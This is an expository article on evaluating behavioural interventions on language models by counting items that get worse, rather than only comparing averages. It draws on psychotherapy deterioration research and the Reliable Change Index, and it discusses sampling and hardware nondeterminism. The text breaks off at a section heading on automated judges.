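# Counting who gets worse when a behavioural intervention is applied to a model

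## What can an average improvement hide?

A behavioural intervention is a change that developers make to a language model, or to its instructions, to improve how it behaves. It may be a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), a steering vector (a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs), or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). Developers typically want a model that refuses dangerous requests, answers harmless ones, and doesn't simply agree with the user. To test the intervention, they score the model on a set of prompts before and after, and compare the averages.

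A model's average score can rise while the model gets worse on many prompts. Researchers who study model updates have counted such cases for several years, but the practice has not spread far. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, observe that people still judge each new release almost entirely by its average accuracy.

### The parts of a before-and-after evaluation

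Such a comparison needs a model, an intervention, a set of items and a scoring rule. An item is one prompt, question or scenario, and a trial is a single attempt at it. These terms come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The scoring rule may be as simple as matching a multiple-choice letter. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a rubric (a list of criteria for each grade) and often have a second language model apply it. The guidance covers tests of what a model can do, not tests of how it tends to behave, but the same terms apply to both.

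NIST, the US standards institute, notes in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that evaluators often report one number, the proportion of correct outputs across the items. This number reflects both the model's pass probability on each item and random variation between runs. The pass probability is the chance that the model gives the desired response, over many independent runs. Runs vary because language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, estimate the pass probability by running each model on each item 40 times and counting the passes. Some of their items test whether a model refuses harmful requests, others whether it refuses harmless ones, and others whether it resists sycophancy, the tendency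 to side with the user against the facts.

The same average can come from quite different pass probabilities on individual questions. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their pass rates varied a lot between questions. On questions about formal logic, they were less consistent on each question, and their pass rates varied less between questions.

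An item gets worse when its pass probability falls, but comparing one run before an intervention with one run after can miss even a large drop. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, both runs will still pass 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6). An item whose pass probability has not changed can also pass the first run and fail the second, so that it appears to have got worse. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. Most evaluations nevertheless have only one run per item, and the simplest way to count changes uses those single results.

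### Net change and gross change

With one result before and one after, every item falls into one of four cells.

| | Passes after | Fails after |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | passed both times | lost |
| **Failed before** | gained | failed both times |

The number of passes before the intervention is "passed both times" plus "lost". The number after is "passed both times" plus "gained". Subtract one from the other and the items that passed both times cancel, which leaves

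mean change = (gained − lost) ÷ number of items.

The average therefore depends only on the difference between the two cells where something changed. Their sizes drop out. Take 1,000 prompts on which a model rises from 700 passes to 730, a gain of three percentage points. All of the following fit:

| | Passed both times | Gained | Lost | Failed both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lost | 700 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
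| A hundred lost | 600 | 130 | 100 | 170 |
| The most that can be lost | 430 | 300 | 270 | 0 |

The net change is 30 prompts in every row, but the gross change, gained plus lost, runs from 30 to 570. The last row is the limit because the model started with only 300 failures, so it could gain at most 300 prompts. That case is unlikely in practice, but the two averages don't rule it out. To tell the rows apart, an evaluator has to keep the result for each prompt and compare the two runs prompt by prompt.

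The difference matters if a gain on one item can't make up for a loss on another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this is the case for knowledge, since a model that has learned the name of one US president has not made up for forgetting another. The same goes for behaviour, because a user whose question is among the 100 lost prompts gets no benefit from the 130 that improved.

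Losses and gains almost cancelled out in a study of continual learning, which means teaching a model something new without damaging what it already does. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3-4B on 256 rows of medical questions. They then tested it on four tasks it had not been trained on: science questions, ambiguous pronouns, physical common sense and arithmetic word problems. On average, 3.56% of the examples went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. With 512 items per task, that is roughly 73 answers lost and 74 gained out of 2,048. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the training had not affected these tasks.

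The evidence is also thin in other ways. It comes from one fairly small model and two training seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples). The intervention taught the model medicine and wasn't meant to improve its behaviour. The flips are raw counts, and many may be noise. Harmon and colleagues point out that two classifiers guessing at random between two options would appear to "lose" a quarter of all items. The case shows that cancellation on this scale happens, but not how often it happens or how much of it reflects lasting damage.

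### How machine learning came to count negative flips

Checking an update item by item comes from software engineering, where a "regression" is something that used to work and has stopped working. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to systems that advise people. Their compatibility score is the share of items the old model got right that the new model also gets right. To test whether compatibility mattered, they had paid volunteers sort objects with the help of an AI adviser whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. When the improved adviser made new kinds of mistake, the human-AI teams did worse than teams that had received no update, because people had learned when to trust the old adviser.

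The term now in use arrived with Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers. Their motivating example is photo software whose new version makes mistakes on old pictures that the previous version had labelled correctly. They call each such case a negative flip and define the negative flip rate over N items as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old model right on item i, and new model wrong on item i],

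where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This is the "lost" cell divided by the number of items.

Yan and colleagues found that the negative flip rate could vary separately from accuracy. Two copies of ResNet-152 trained from different random starting points both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Moving from the much weaker, older AlexNet to ResNet-152 cut errors sharply but still produced a negative flip rate of about 3%. The rate could also fall without an improvement in accuracy. In another experiment, they trained the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had got right. Negative flips dropped from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate stayed at about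 30%.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the measure to language models. They fine-tuned BERT, then a widely used language model, and compared it with possible replacements. In recognising duplicate questions, a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the items flipped from right to wrong, about eight times the gain.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) extended this counting to the models behind chatbots. They adapted Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 to the same tasks and compared the results. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. The negative flip rate, the share of items that Llama 1 got right and Llama 2 got wrong, was 10.27%. Llama 2 must therefore have corrected Llama 1's errors on about 10.44% of the items to score 0.17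 points higher.

Summaries can't be marked simply right or wrong, so Echterhoff and colleagues scored each one by its overlap with a reference text and counted every item whose score fell by any amount. By that rule, 48.96% of the summaries got worse from Llama 1 to Llama 2, although the average score rose slightly. The figure depends heavily on the rule, which counts a summary that loses one matching word the same as one that has become useless. The researchers therefore also measure the average size of the losses.

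Later papers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu divide the number of lost items by the number the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide by the total number of items. In the example of 1,000 prompts, where the old model got 700 right and 100 of those were lost, the first method gives 14.3% and the second gives 10%. Cho and colleagues report both rates, along with a "retention" figure that matches the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues and would be 85.7% here. A published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

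*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now use negative flips to measure the damage from version updates and from preference alignment, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. Most of this work, though, has involved questions with a known right answer. When a response is a refusal or flattery, the scoring rule has to define what counts as right, so a flip is only as reliable as that rule.

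### Who, or what, got worse?

So far we have counted the prompts that get worse. Prompts are the easiest unit to count, but a test set gives them equal weight regardless of how often people use them. One of the 100 lost prompts might represent a question that nobody asks, while another might represent one that thousands of people ask every day. To turn a count of prompts into a count of people, we need to know how often each kind of prompt comes up.

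Sometimes the unit of interest is a whole class of prompts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two ways a model may change its answer under pressure from a user. In the first, the model starts out right and gives way to a user who offers no new information. In the second, it starts out wrong and corrects itself when the user supplies evidence. Training against sycophancy should reduce the first kind of change, and the paper's thesis is that it can also damage the second. With only two classes, reporting which one got worse is more useful than reporting how many did, because a model that no longer responds to evidence has a different fault from a sycophantic one.

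An average can also hide differences between languages. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated conversations among groups of ten AI agents and varied how many of them were instructed to behave ethically. As that number increased, an index of unhealthy group behaviour fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English but rose by 0.77 in Japanese. Across 16 languages, the index fell as intended in eight and rose or showed no clear change in the other eight. The Japanese reversal did not hold across the three model families that Fukui tested, so it depends on the model as well as the language. Counting languages also gives a language with few speakers the same weight as English, and does not show how many conversations within each language went badly.

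A small number of errors can be serious if they fall on one group of people. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned from experience to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98% but introduces new errors on elderly patients. If they made up a fifth of all patients and all the remaining errors fell on them, the system would be wrong about one elderly patient in ten, even though the update had cut its total errors by more than half.

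Finally, an average improvement can hide trained copies of the model that got worse. Repeating the same training with a new seed produces a slightly different model each time, and the recipe may help some copies and harm others. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that three copies of a very small Turkish language model, trained on identical data, had 3, 9 and 18 failures on a test of 50 trials. Larger models may well vary less. A count of copies that got worse is evidence about the training recipe, but users interact only with the one copy that the developer releases.

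## What did psychotherapy learn by counting patients who got worse?

Psychotherapy researchers faced a similar problem in the 1960s. They usually tested therapy by comparing the average change in treated and untreated groups, and in many early studies the two averages were about the same. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had argued since 1952 that patients in therapy recovered no more often than people who simply waited. The psychologist Allen Bergin looked at how individual patients had changed and reached a different conclusion.

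### Bergin and the deterioration effect

*Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) describes Bergin's 1966 review of seven studies in which treated and untreated groups had done equally well on average. Most untreated people had improved somewhat, and by similar amounts, while the treated patients were, in Bergin's words, "dispersed all the way from marked improvement to marked deterioration". Therapy seemed to have helped some patients a good deal and left others worse off, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

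Psychologists paid more attention to the patients who had improved, because their improvement was the first objective evidence against Eysenck. Nobody could go back and find out which patients had got worse, or why. Bergin kept looking, and by 1971 he had found 30 studies in which deterioration was greater among treated patients than in the comparison groups.

The early studies were weak, as Bergin acknowledged. Treated and untreated groups often differed in how ill they were at the start, and people in the untreated groups often found help elsewhere. In one well-known study, ten therapists with no formal training worked with boys at risk of delinquency for up to five years, using whatever methods they thought best. A group that was more varied at the start, or therapists who differed widely in skill, could have produced the same wide spread of outcomes. The studies were good evidence that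 an average can hide deterioration, but much weaker evidence of how often therapy causes it.

By the 1990s, large randomised trials had established that many psychological treatments work, but researchers still mostly reported average results or the percentage of patients who responded, which could hide the patients who got worse. Barlow gives the example of a trial by Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, who tested a form of debriefing on people injured in road accidents and found no overall effect. They then separated the people who had shown few symptoms of trauma after the accident from those who had shown many. Debriefing made no difference to people with few symptoms, but it left people with many symptoms considerably worse off than similar people who had not received it, both four months and three years later.

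### The Reliable Change Index

To report deterioration routinely, researchers needed a rule for deciding when a patient had got worse. The usual rule comes from Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*. They objected that comparing group averages doesn't show how much patients vary in their response, and that a statistically large effect can still be trivial. If everyone on an obesity treatment loses about two pounds, the standard measure of effect size can be large even though nobody is noticeably thinner.

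Psychotherapy researchers wanted to classify each patient separately, but questionnaire scores are noisy. Someone who fills in the same depression questionnaire twice in a week may well get two different scores without their depression changing. The Reliable Change Index is used to identify changes large enough that this noise alone would rarely produce them.

Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, sets out the derivation. It starts from the assumption that every observed score is a true score plus a random error. The reliability of a questionnaire, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. The remaining share, 1 − r, is error. Taking the square root to get back to the units of the questionnaire gives the standard error of measurement:

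SEM = SD × √(1 − r),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores before treatment. A change score contains two such errors, one from each occasion. If they are independent their variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is

S_diff = SEM × √2.

When errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The threshold for reliable change is therefore

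1.96 × S_diff = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − r).

A depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9 has a standard error of measurement of 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2 points. Multiplying that by √2 and then by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 8.8 points. A patient whose score rises from 20 to 30 has reliably deteriorated. A patient who goes from 20 to 27 falls in the indeterminate group, which may include people who really did get worse. The threshold depends heavily on the reliability. At 0.75, it would be about 13.9 points, and neither patient would count as reliably deteriorated.

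Jacobson, Follette and Revenstorf left the √2 out of the first version of the formula, which they published in 1984. Christensen and Mendoza added it two years later, and *Reliable Change Index (RCI)* reports that the original authors accepted the correction immediately. Without the √2, the threshold in the example falls to 6.2 points, and about 17% of people who had not changed would cross it in one direction or the other.

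Even the correct formula produces some false alarms. By design, 5% of unchanged people will cross the threshold, half in each direction. Evans (2025), in *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)*, simulated 40,000 cases in which the true score stayed the same, and the formula classed 1,023 of them (2.6%) as reliably deteriorated. A deterioration rate of two or three per cent can therefore appear when nobody has got worse. False alarms are rarer if most patients have improved, because the noise then has to outweigh a real gain.

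### When does a reliable change matter?

A change can be real and still make little difference to a patient's life. Jacobson and Truax therefore called an improvement clinically significant only if it exceeded the threshold for reliable change and left the patient closer to the healthy population than to the population of patients. They suggested several cut-offs for the second condition, the simplest of which lies halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

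In their made-up example, higher scores are better. Patients average 40 points and healthy people 60, so the cut-off is 50. One patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5. With a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.8, S_diff is 4.74 points, and the gain of 15 points is 3.16 times as large. The patient has reliably improved but has not recovered, because 47.5 is still below the cut-off.

Jacobson and Truax also applied the method to 30 couples who had received marital therapy. On one questionnaire about the relationship, 33% recovered, 30% improved without recovering, and 37% were "unimproved or deteriorated". Although the method can count deterioration separately, this last category combines couples who stayed the same with couples who got worse. The paper also prints each couple's scores, which show that only one of the eleven couples in the category had reliably deteriorated. Its score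 fell by 19.5 points, against a threshold of about 10. Another couple's score fell by nine points, just short of the threshold.

### How often do patients get worse?

*Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018), which pooled the results of earlier studies, found that only 6% of trials comparing therapy for depression with a control group reported a deterioration rate. Therapists' impressions are not a good substitute because, according to *Training implications of harmful effects*, therapists tend to underestimate how often treatment goes badly.

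Across 18 trials that did report deterioration, with 23 comparisons between therapy and control groups, the risk of deterioration in therapy was 0.39 times the risk in the control groups. The median rate in therapy was 4%, although in some trials it exceeded 10%. Treating about 20 patients would prevent one case of deterioration. The trials defined deterioration too differently for the rates themselves to be pooled. Most of the trials had some risk of bias, and researchers who choose to report deterioration may differ from those who don't.

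Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, tried to get around the missing reports. They collected 40 randomised trials with 3,779 participants. For 38 therapy groups they estimated that 6% of young people had reliably deteriorated, against 13% in the control groups. At those rates, about 13 young people would need therapy to prevent one case. (The abstract gives this number as 5.1, but the results section gives 12.8, which fits the two rates.)

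These percentages are estimates rather than counts of patients, because most trials had published only the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Cuijpers and colleagues derived a cut-off from a group's average score at the start, then used the mean and spread of the final scores to estimate how many patients had ended up beyond it. The calculation assumes a normal distribution and a reliability of 0.75. It may also misclassify a patient who started out severely depressed and stayed that way, since that patient could end up beyond the cut-off without having got worse.

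Better data exist for self-guided internet therapy, in which people work through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy without a therapist. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, obtained individual records from 13 of the 16 eligible trials, so they could classify each of the 3,805 participants directly. Of those who received the therapy, 5.8% deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of the controls. They looked for but found no characteristics of the participants or the studies that predicted who got worse.

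In all three analyses, people in the control groups got worse more often than people in therapy. In the trials with young people, some controls were on a waiting list, while others received usual care or another comparison treatment. A clinic that saw 6% of its young patients get worse would have less reason to suspect its therapy if it learned that 13% of similar patients got worse without it. Depression comes and goes, and some patients will be worse after three months whatever a therapist does. A control group shows roughly how many patients in therapy would have got worse anyway, but not which ones.

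A low rate without a control group is just as hard to interpret. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* (Opsahl, Meinert and Brødsgaard, 2026) evaluated a Danish video therapy service run by the researchers' own employer. Fewer than 2% of clients reliably deteriorated on any of three questionnaires, a lower rate than in any of the trials above. But the evaluation had no control group, and it covered only the 1,221 clients who had filled in all the questionnaires both before and after therapy. The service had recorded 5,876 courses of therapy in total. If clients who felt worse were less likely to return the final questionnaires, the true rate was higher. When the researchers assumed that clients without a final score had not changed, the average improvement shrank to about a third of its original size.

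The modern results also contradict Bergin's finding of more deterioration with therapy than without it. Therapists now have better training and clearer methods, which may explain some of the difference, but the early groups were so poorly matched that it is hard to tell how much changed.

### One in 17 or one in five?

Within months, McAleavey (2022) disputed the 6% figure for young people in a letter to the journal titled *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*. The objection was that the Reliable Change Index counts only people whose scores changed by more than noise is likely to explain. It therefore often misses patients who really got worse by a moderate amount. The index left 40% of the therapy patients and 55% of the controls unclassified, and some of them must have got worse.

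McAleavey estimated how many from the published percentages alone. The calculation measures change in units of S_diff, and negative numbers mean symptoms fell, so the thresholds are −1.96 and +1.96. It has three steps.

1. Find the normal curve that fits the published results. Among therapy patients, 54% reliably improved and 6% reliably deteriorated. The only normal curve with 54% of its area below −1.96 and 6% above +1.96 has a mean of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70.
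2. Remove the noise. The variance of the observed changes is the variance of the true changes plus the variance of the noise, which is 1 in these units. The true changes therefore have a standard deviation of √(2.70² − 1²), or about 2.50.
3. Measure the area above zero. A normal curve with a mean of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.50 has 19% of its area above zero, so 19% of patients truly got worse.

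The same steps raise the figure for the control groups from 13% to 36%.

| | Therapy | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 54% | 32% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 6% | 13% |
| Mean change, in units of S_diff | −2.23 | −0.81 |
| Spread of observed changes | 2.70 | 2.46 |
| Spread of true changes | 2.50 | 2.24 |
| Truly got worse | 19% | 36% |

The table shows a weak form of the pattern Bergin described, because true changes vary slightly more with therapy than without. But the average improvement is so much larger with therapy that fewer patients end up worse.

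The 19% includes every decline, however small. On McAleavey's curve, about 10% of patients got worse by more than one S_diff and about 5% by more than the threshold of 1.96, so roughly half of the 19% declined by less than one S_diff. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.75, that means anything up to seven points, which covers some changes that nobody would notice and others that a patient probably would. McAleavey considers any true decline serious, because patients should not become more depressed during treatment. That is a reasonable standard for a therapist, but it means that the 19% and the 6% measure different things.

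The normal curve is a bigger problem, because other distributions fit the published percentages equally well. Suppose that 54% of patients improved by four times S_diff, 40% did not change at all, and 6% got worse by three times S_diff. With measurement noise added, about 54% would show reliable improvement and about 6% reliable deterioration, matching the published results, but only 6% would truly have got worse. A normal curve cannot represent a large group of patients who stayed the same, so fitting one means counting each of them as slightly better or slightly worse.

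McAleavey acknowledges that the reanalysis rests on strong assumptions, but replies that Cuijpers and colleagues made the same ones. That is fair, since they also used normal curves to arrive at the 6%, but it doesn't make the 19% more reliable. The letter also treats the 6% as a share of individual changes, when it came from group averages. The 19% is best read as what would follow if true changes were normally distributed. Researchers could test that assumption with individual records from the trials, but not with the published percentages.

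Two of McAleavey's points do not depend on the exact figure. First, a rate of reliable deterioration counts only patients whose decline is larger than measurement error would plausibly explain, so it can easily be lower than the share who got worse. Second, Cuijpers and colleagues were wrong to call reliable deterioration "clinically significant deterioration", because they tested only for reliable change. Whichever figure we use, patients in therapy did better than the controls.

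### Is the index too strict?

Before the letter, the preprint *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (McAleavey, 2021) had already argued more broadly that researchers often miscalculate the index and that it is very insensitive to real change. The journal version (McAleavey, 2024) concludes that the index is rarely the best method available.

*Supplement to: When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (2023) illustrates the problem with the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, using a threshold of 5.2 points. A patient whose true score changes by three points has a 21% chance of crossing the threshold. The chance is 48% for a change of five points and 86% for a change of eight.

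Patients often cross the threshold partly because of noise, so their scores tend to overstate how much they changed. If the true change equals one S_diff, the observed change will cross the threshold only 17% of the time, and when it does, it will average about 2.5 times the true change. In a simulation of 50,000 people, the scores of those classed as reliably deteriorated overstated their decline by an average of 7.9 points, on a scale where true scores had a standard deviation of 10. Many of these people would seem to recover at the next measurement even if their true scores stayed the same.

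The supplement compares the index with a simpler rule: whether the score went up or down. For a true change of three points on the PHQ-9, the simple rule gets the direction right 83% of the time, against 21% for the index. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the index, because it counts every case the index leaves undecided as a mistake. If nobody has changed, the simple rule will class close to half of the patients as worse, so it would be a poor way to decide whether a treatment does harm. It makes sense when missing a real decline is as bad as reporting a false one, which is one of the situations McAleavey has in mind.

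Blampied replied to the preprint, mainly about which measure of reliability to use. McAleavey wanted only test-retest reliability, which researchers measure by giving people the same questionnaire twice within a short time. Many researchers instead use Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within one sitting agree. Cuijpers and colleagues assumed an alpha of 0.75. Blampied objected that many questionnaires have no suitable test-retest figure, so the stricter rule would often prevent researchers from using the index. Blampied concluded that the index remains useful if researchers explain exactly how they calculated it.

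This does not really answer the objection that the index misses too much. Blampied mentions that some researchers replace 1.96 with 1.645. In the earlier example, that would lower the threshold from 8.8 points to 7.4, but 10% of unchanged patients would cross it instead of 5%. Others think the usual threshold is about right, or even a minimum. Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024), in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, argue that researchers should not treat a change as meaningful unless it is also statistically significant for the individual.

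Researchers also disagree about where the standard deviation should come from. Blampied would take it from a published study of a similar population, while Evans argues that it has to come from the patients in the dataset itself. *Improving the Reliability of the Reliable Change Index* points out that a threshold based on each study's own sample will vary from study to study by chance. The threshold can also be badly wrong if the reliability comes from a different source. In one of Evans's simulations, a clinic turns away the mildest quarter of cases and the most severe tenth. The remaining patients' scores vary less, so the standard deviation falls by almost half and the threshold falls with it, but the noise in their scores stays nearly the same. If the clinic kept using the old reliability of 0.8, by these figures more than a quarter of patients who had not changed would cross the threshold.

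The most effective remedy is to measure each person several times on each occasion. In the supplement's example, a child's height is measured once and then again a month later, with a typical error of half a centimetre. The child has to appear at least 1.4 centimetres taller before we can rule out measurement error. With five measurements on each occasion, 0.7 centimetres is enough. Depressed patients are unlikely to fill in the same questionnaire five times in a row, and if they did, they would probably remember their answers. A language model can answer the same prompt 40 times with no memory of its earlier answers, although pass-or-fail results need a different formula from questionnaire scores.

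## How much do a model's answers change when nothing has been done to it?

Psychotherapy researchers usually infer the noise in a questionnaire from its published reliability. An evaluator can measure a language model's noise more directly by running the unchanged model on the same items a second time (a rerun control) and counting the answers that change.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two runs of the same model, which it calls a "null test". Kaplan argues that if a study finds that a model's misalignment rate rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, we can't interpret the rise without knowing how much two runs of the same model would differ. The closest earlier example Kaplan found compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the same version was asked the same thing again, it gave a different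 answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

### Random sampling

To pick each token (a word or part of a word), a language model scores every candidate, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures it picks lower-scoring tokens more often.

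Suppose an item has pass probability p and nothing about the model changes. The item passes the first run with probability p and fails the second with probability 1 − p. The second run doesn't depend on the first, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of a negative flip = p(1 − p).

If an unchanged model passes an item with probability p on each of two independent runs, the chance of a loss (a pass followed by a fail) is p(1 − p), and the chance of a gain (a fail followed by a pass) is the same. With 1,000 items at p = 0.8, the expected result is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 160 losses and 160 gains. The mean change will be close to zero, even though about 320 items flip. The chance of a loss is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is one in four. At p = 0.99 it is about one in 100.

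In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) put each multiple-choice question to a model ten times and found that average accuracy stayed steady while individual answers changed. At a temperature of 0.3, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct averaged 64.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between runs, but it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten on only 79% of the questions. At a temperature of 1.0, that share fell to 50%, while accuracy still varied by only 0.3 points. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of questions at the lower temperature and 94% at the higher one. Some of the inconsistency does not affect the score, because a model that alternates between two wrong options is wrong every time.

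Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts received more than one label over five runs, depending on the model. The flip rate in a single before-and-after comparison would be lower, because a label has fewer chances to change over two runs than over five.

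### Rounding at temperature zero

In the same study, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts still received more than one label at temperature zero, which should make the output repeatable. The wording varied far more than the labels. Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A prompt may share its batch with two other requests at one moment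 and thirty at the next, depending on how busy the server is. Horace He and colleagues argue that these changes in batch size are the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviewed the post, found the argument convincing.

In a controlled test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran fixed passages through a small Qwen model twice alone, then in a batch of 32. The second solo run changed nothing. Batching changed the top-ranked token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). All 62 were near-ties, where the scores of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05. Near-ties made up only 4.3% of all positions.

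If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one change, and everything after the first change could then differ. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of replies to arithmetic word problems differed somewhere when the problems were run in a batch of 32 instead of alone. Many of those replies presumably reached the same answer in different words.

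Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, compared token probabilities across 50 runs of each prompt. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The underlying scores varied by similar amounts in both cases, but the same change in score has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, adding 0.1 to the gap between their scores moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525, but 0.99 only to about 0.991.

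The pattern was much the same across four models and four types of chip, and across versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Models that are confident at each step, or that give short answers, should therefore change their answers less often. Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew as batch size rose from 2 to 16, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that it barely changed between 2 and 64.

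Engineers can remove this source of noise with batch-invariant operations, which add the numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In the Thinking Machines test, this reduced the number of different completions for one prompt at temperature zero from 80 to one. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the method roughly halves the speed. They also found that storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 eliminated the flips in their test, but required about twice the memory and computation.

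These methods make a run repeatable without making its answers less fragile. Some tokens will still have nearly equal scores, and almost any intervention will shift those scores by more than a rounding error. A fully deterministic rerun could therefore show no flips even when adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would produce dozens. Fixing the random seed at higher temperatures has the same drawback, so it is better to let the randomness vary in a rerun control.

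### Hardware, software and silent updates

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured how many items flip when a change should make no difference. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then repeated the evaluation four times. One repeat used the same setup as the first run, and each of the others changed one part of it.

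| Setup | Accuracy | Items that flipped | Items lost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, on eight H100 chips | 42.43% | – | – |
| Identical rerun | 42.45% | 1.31% | about 160 |
| One chip instead of eight | 42.45% | 2.40% | about 300 |
| A100 chips instead of H100 | 42.58% | 2.73% | about 330 |
| Different serving software | 42.51% | 2.76% | about 340 |

Accuracy never moved by more than 0.15 points, yet about 160 correct answers became wrong when the evaluation was repeated, and about 340 did when the software was changed. Kübler and colleagues take this as a reason not to judge degradation by flips alone. The flip rates are low because the runs used little deliberate randomness. When they ran the model at a temperature of 0.3 on one benchmark, about 20% of its items flipped each time.

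Answers vary more when they are long. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, all at temperature zero. Kübler and colleagues note that accuracy in that study differed by up to 9% for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering.

An evaluator who reaches a model through a company's interface may not know that anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title for undisclosed changes that a provider makes to a model, its system prompt, its safety filters or the routing of requests. All nine providers examined in the paper offer dated or numbered model names, but only five document a name that always refers to the same fixed version, and none publishes enough for an outsider to verify which version is answering.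 From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, since the provider can still replace the model.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 interfaces from ten providers every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They could not confirm the changes, so some may be false alarms. Even so, an evaluator who tests a model in March, writes a new system prompt and tests again in June could easily mistake the effect of a provider's change for the effect of the prompt.

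### The automated judge

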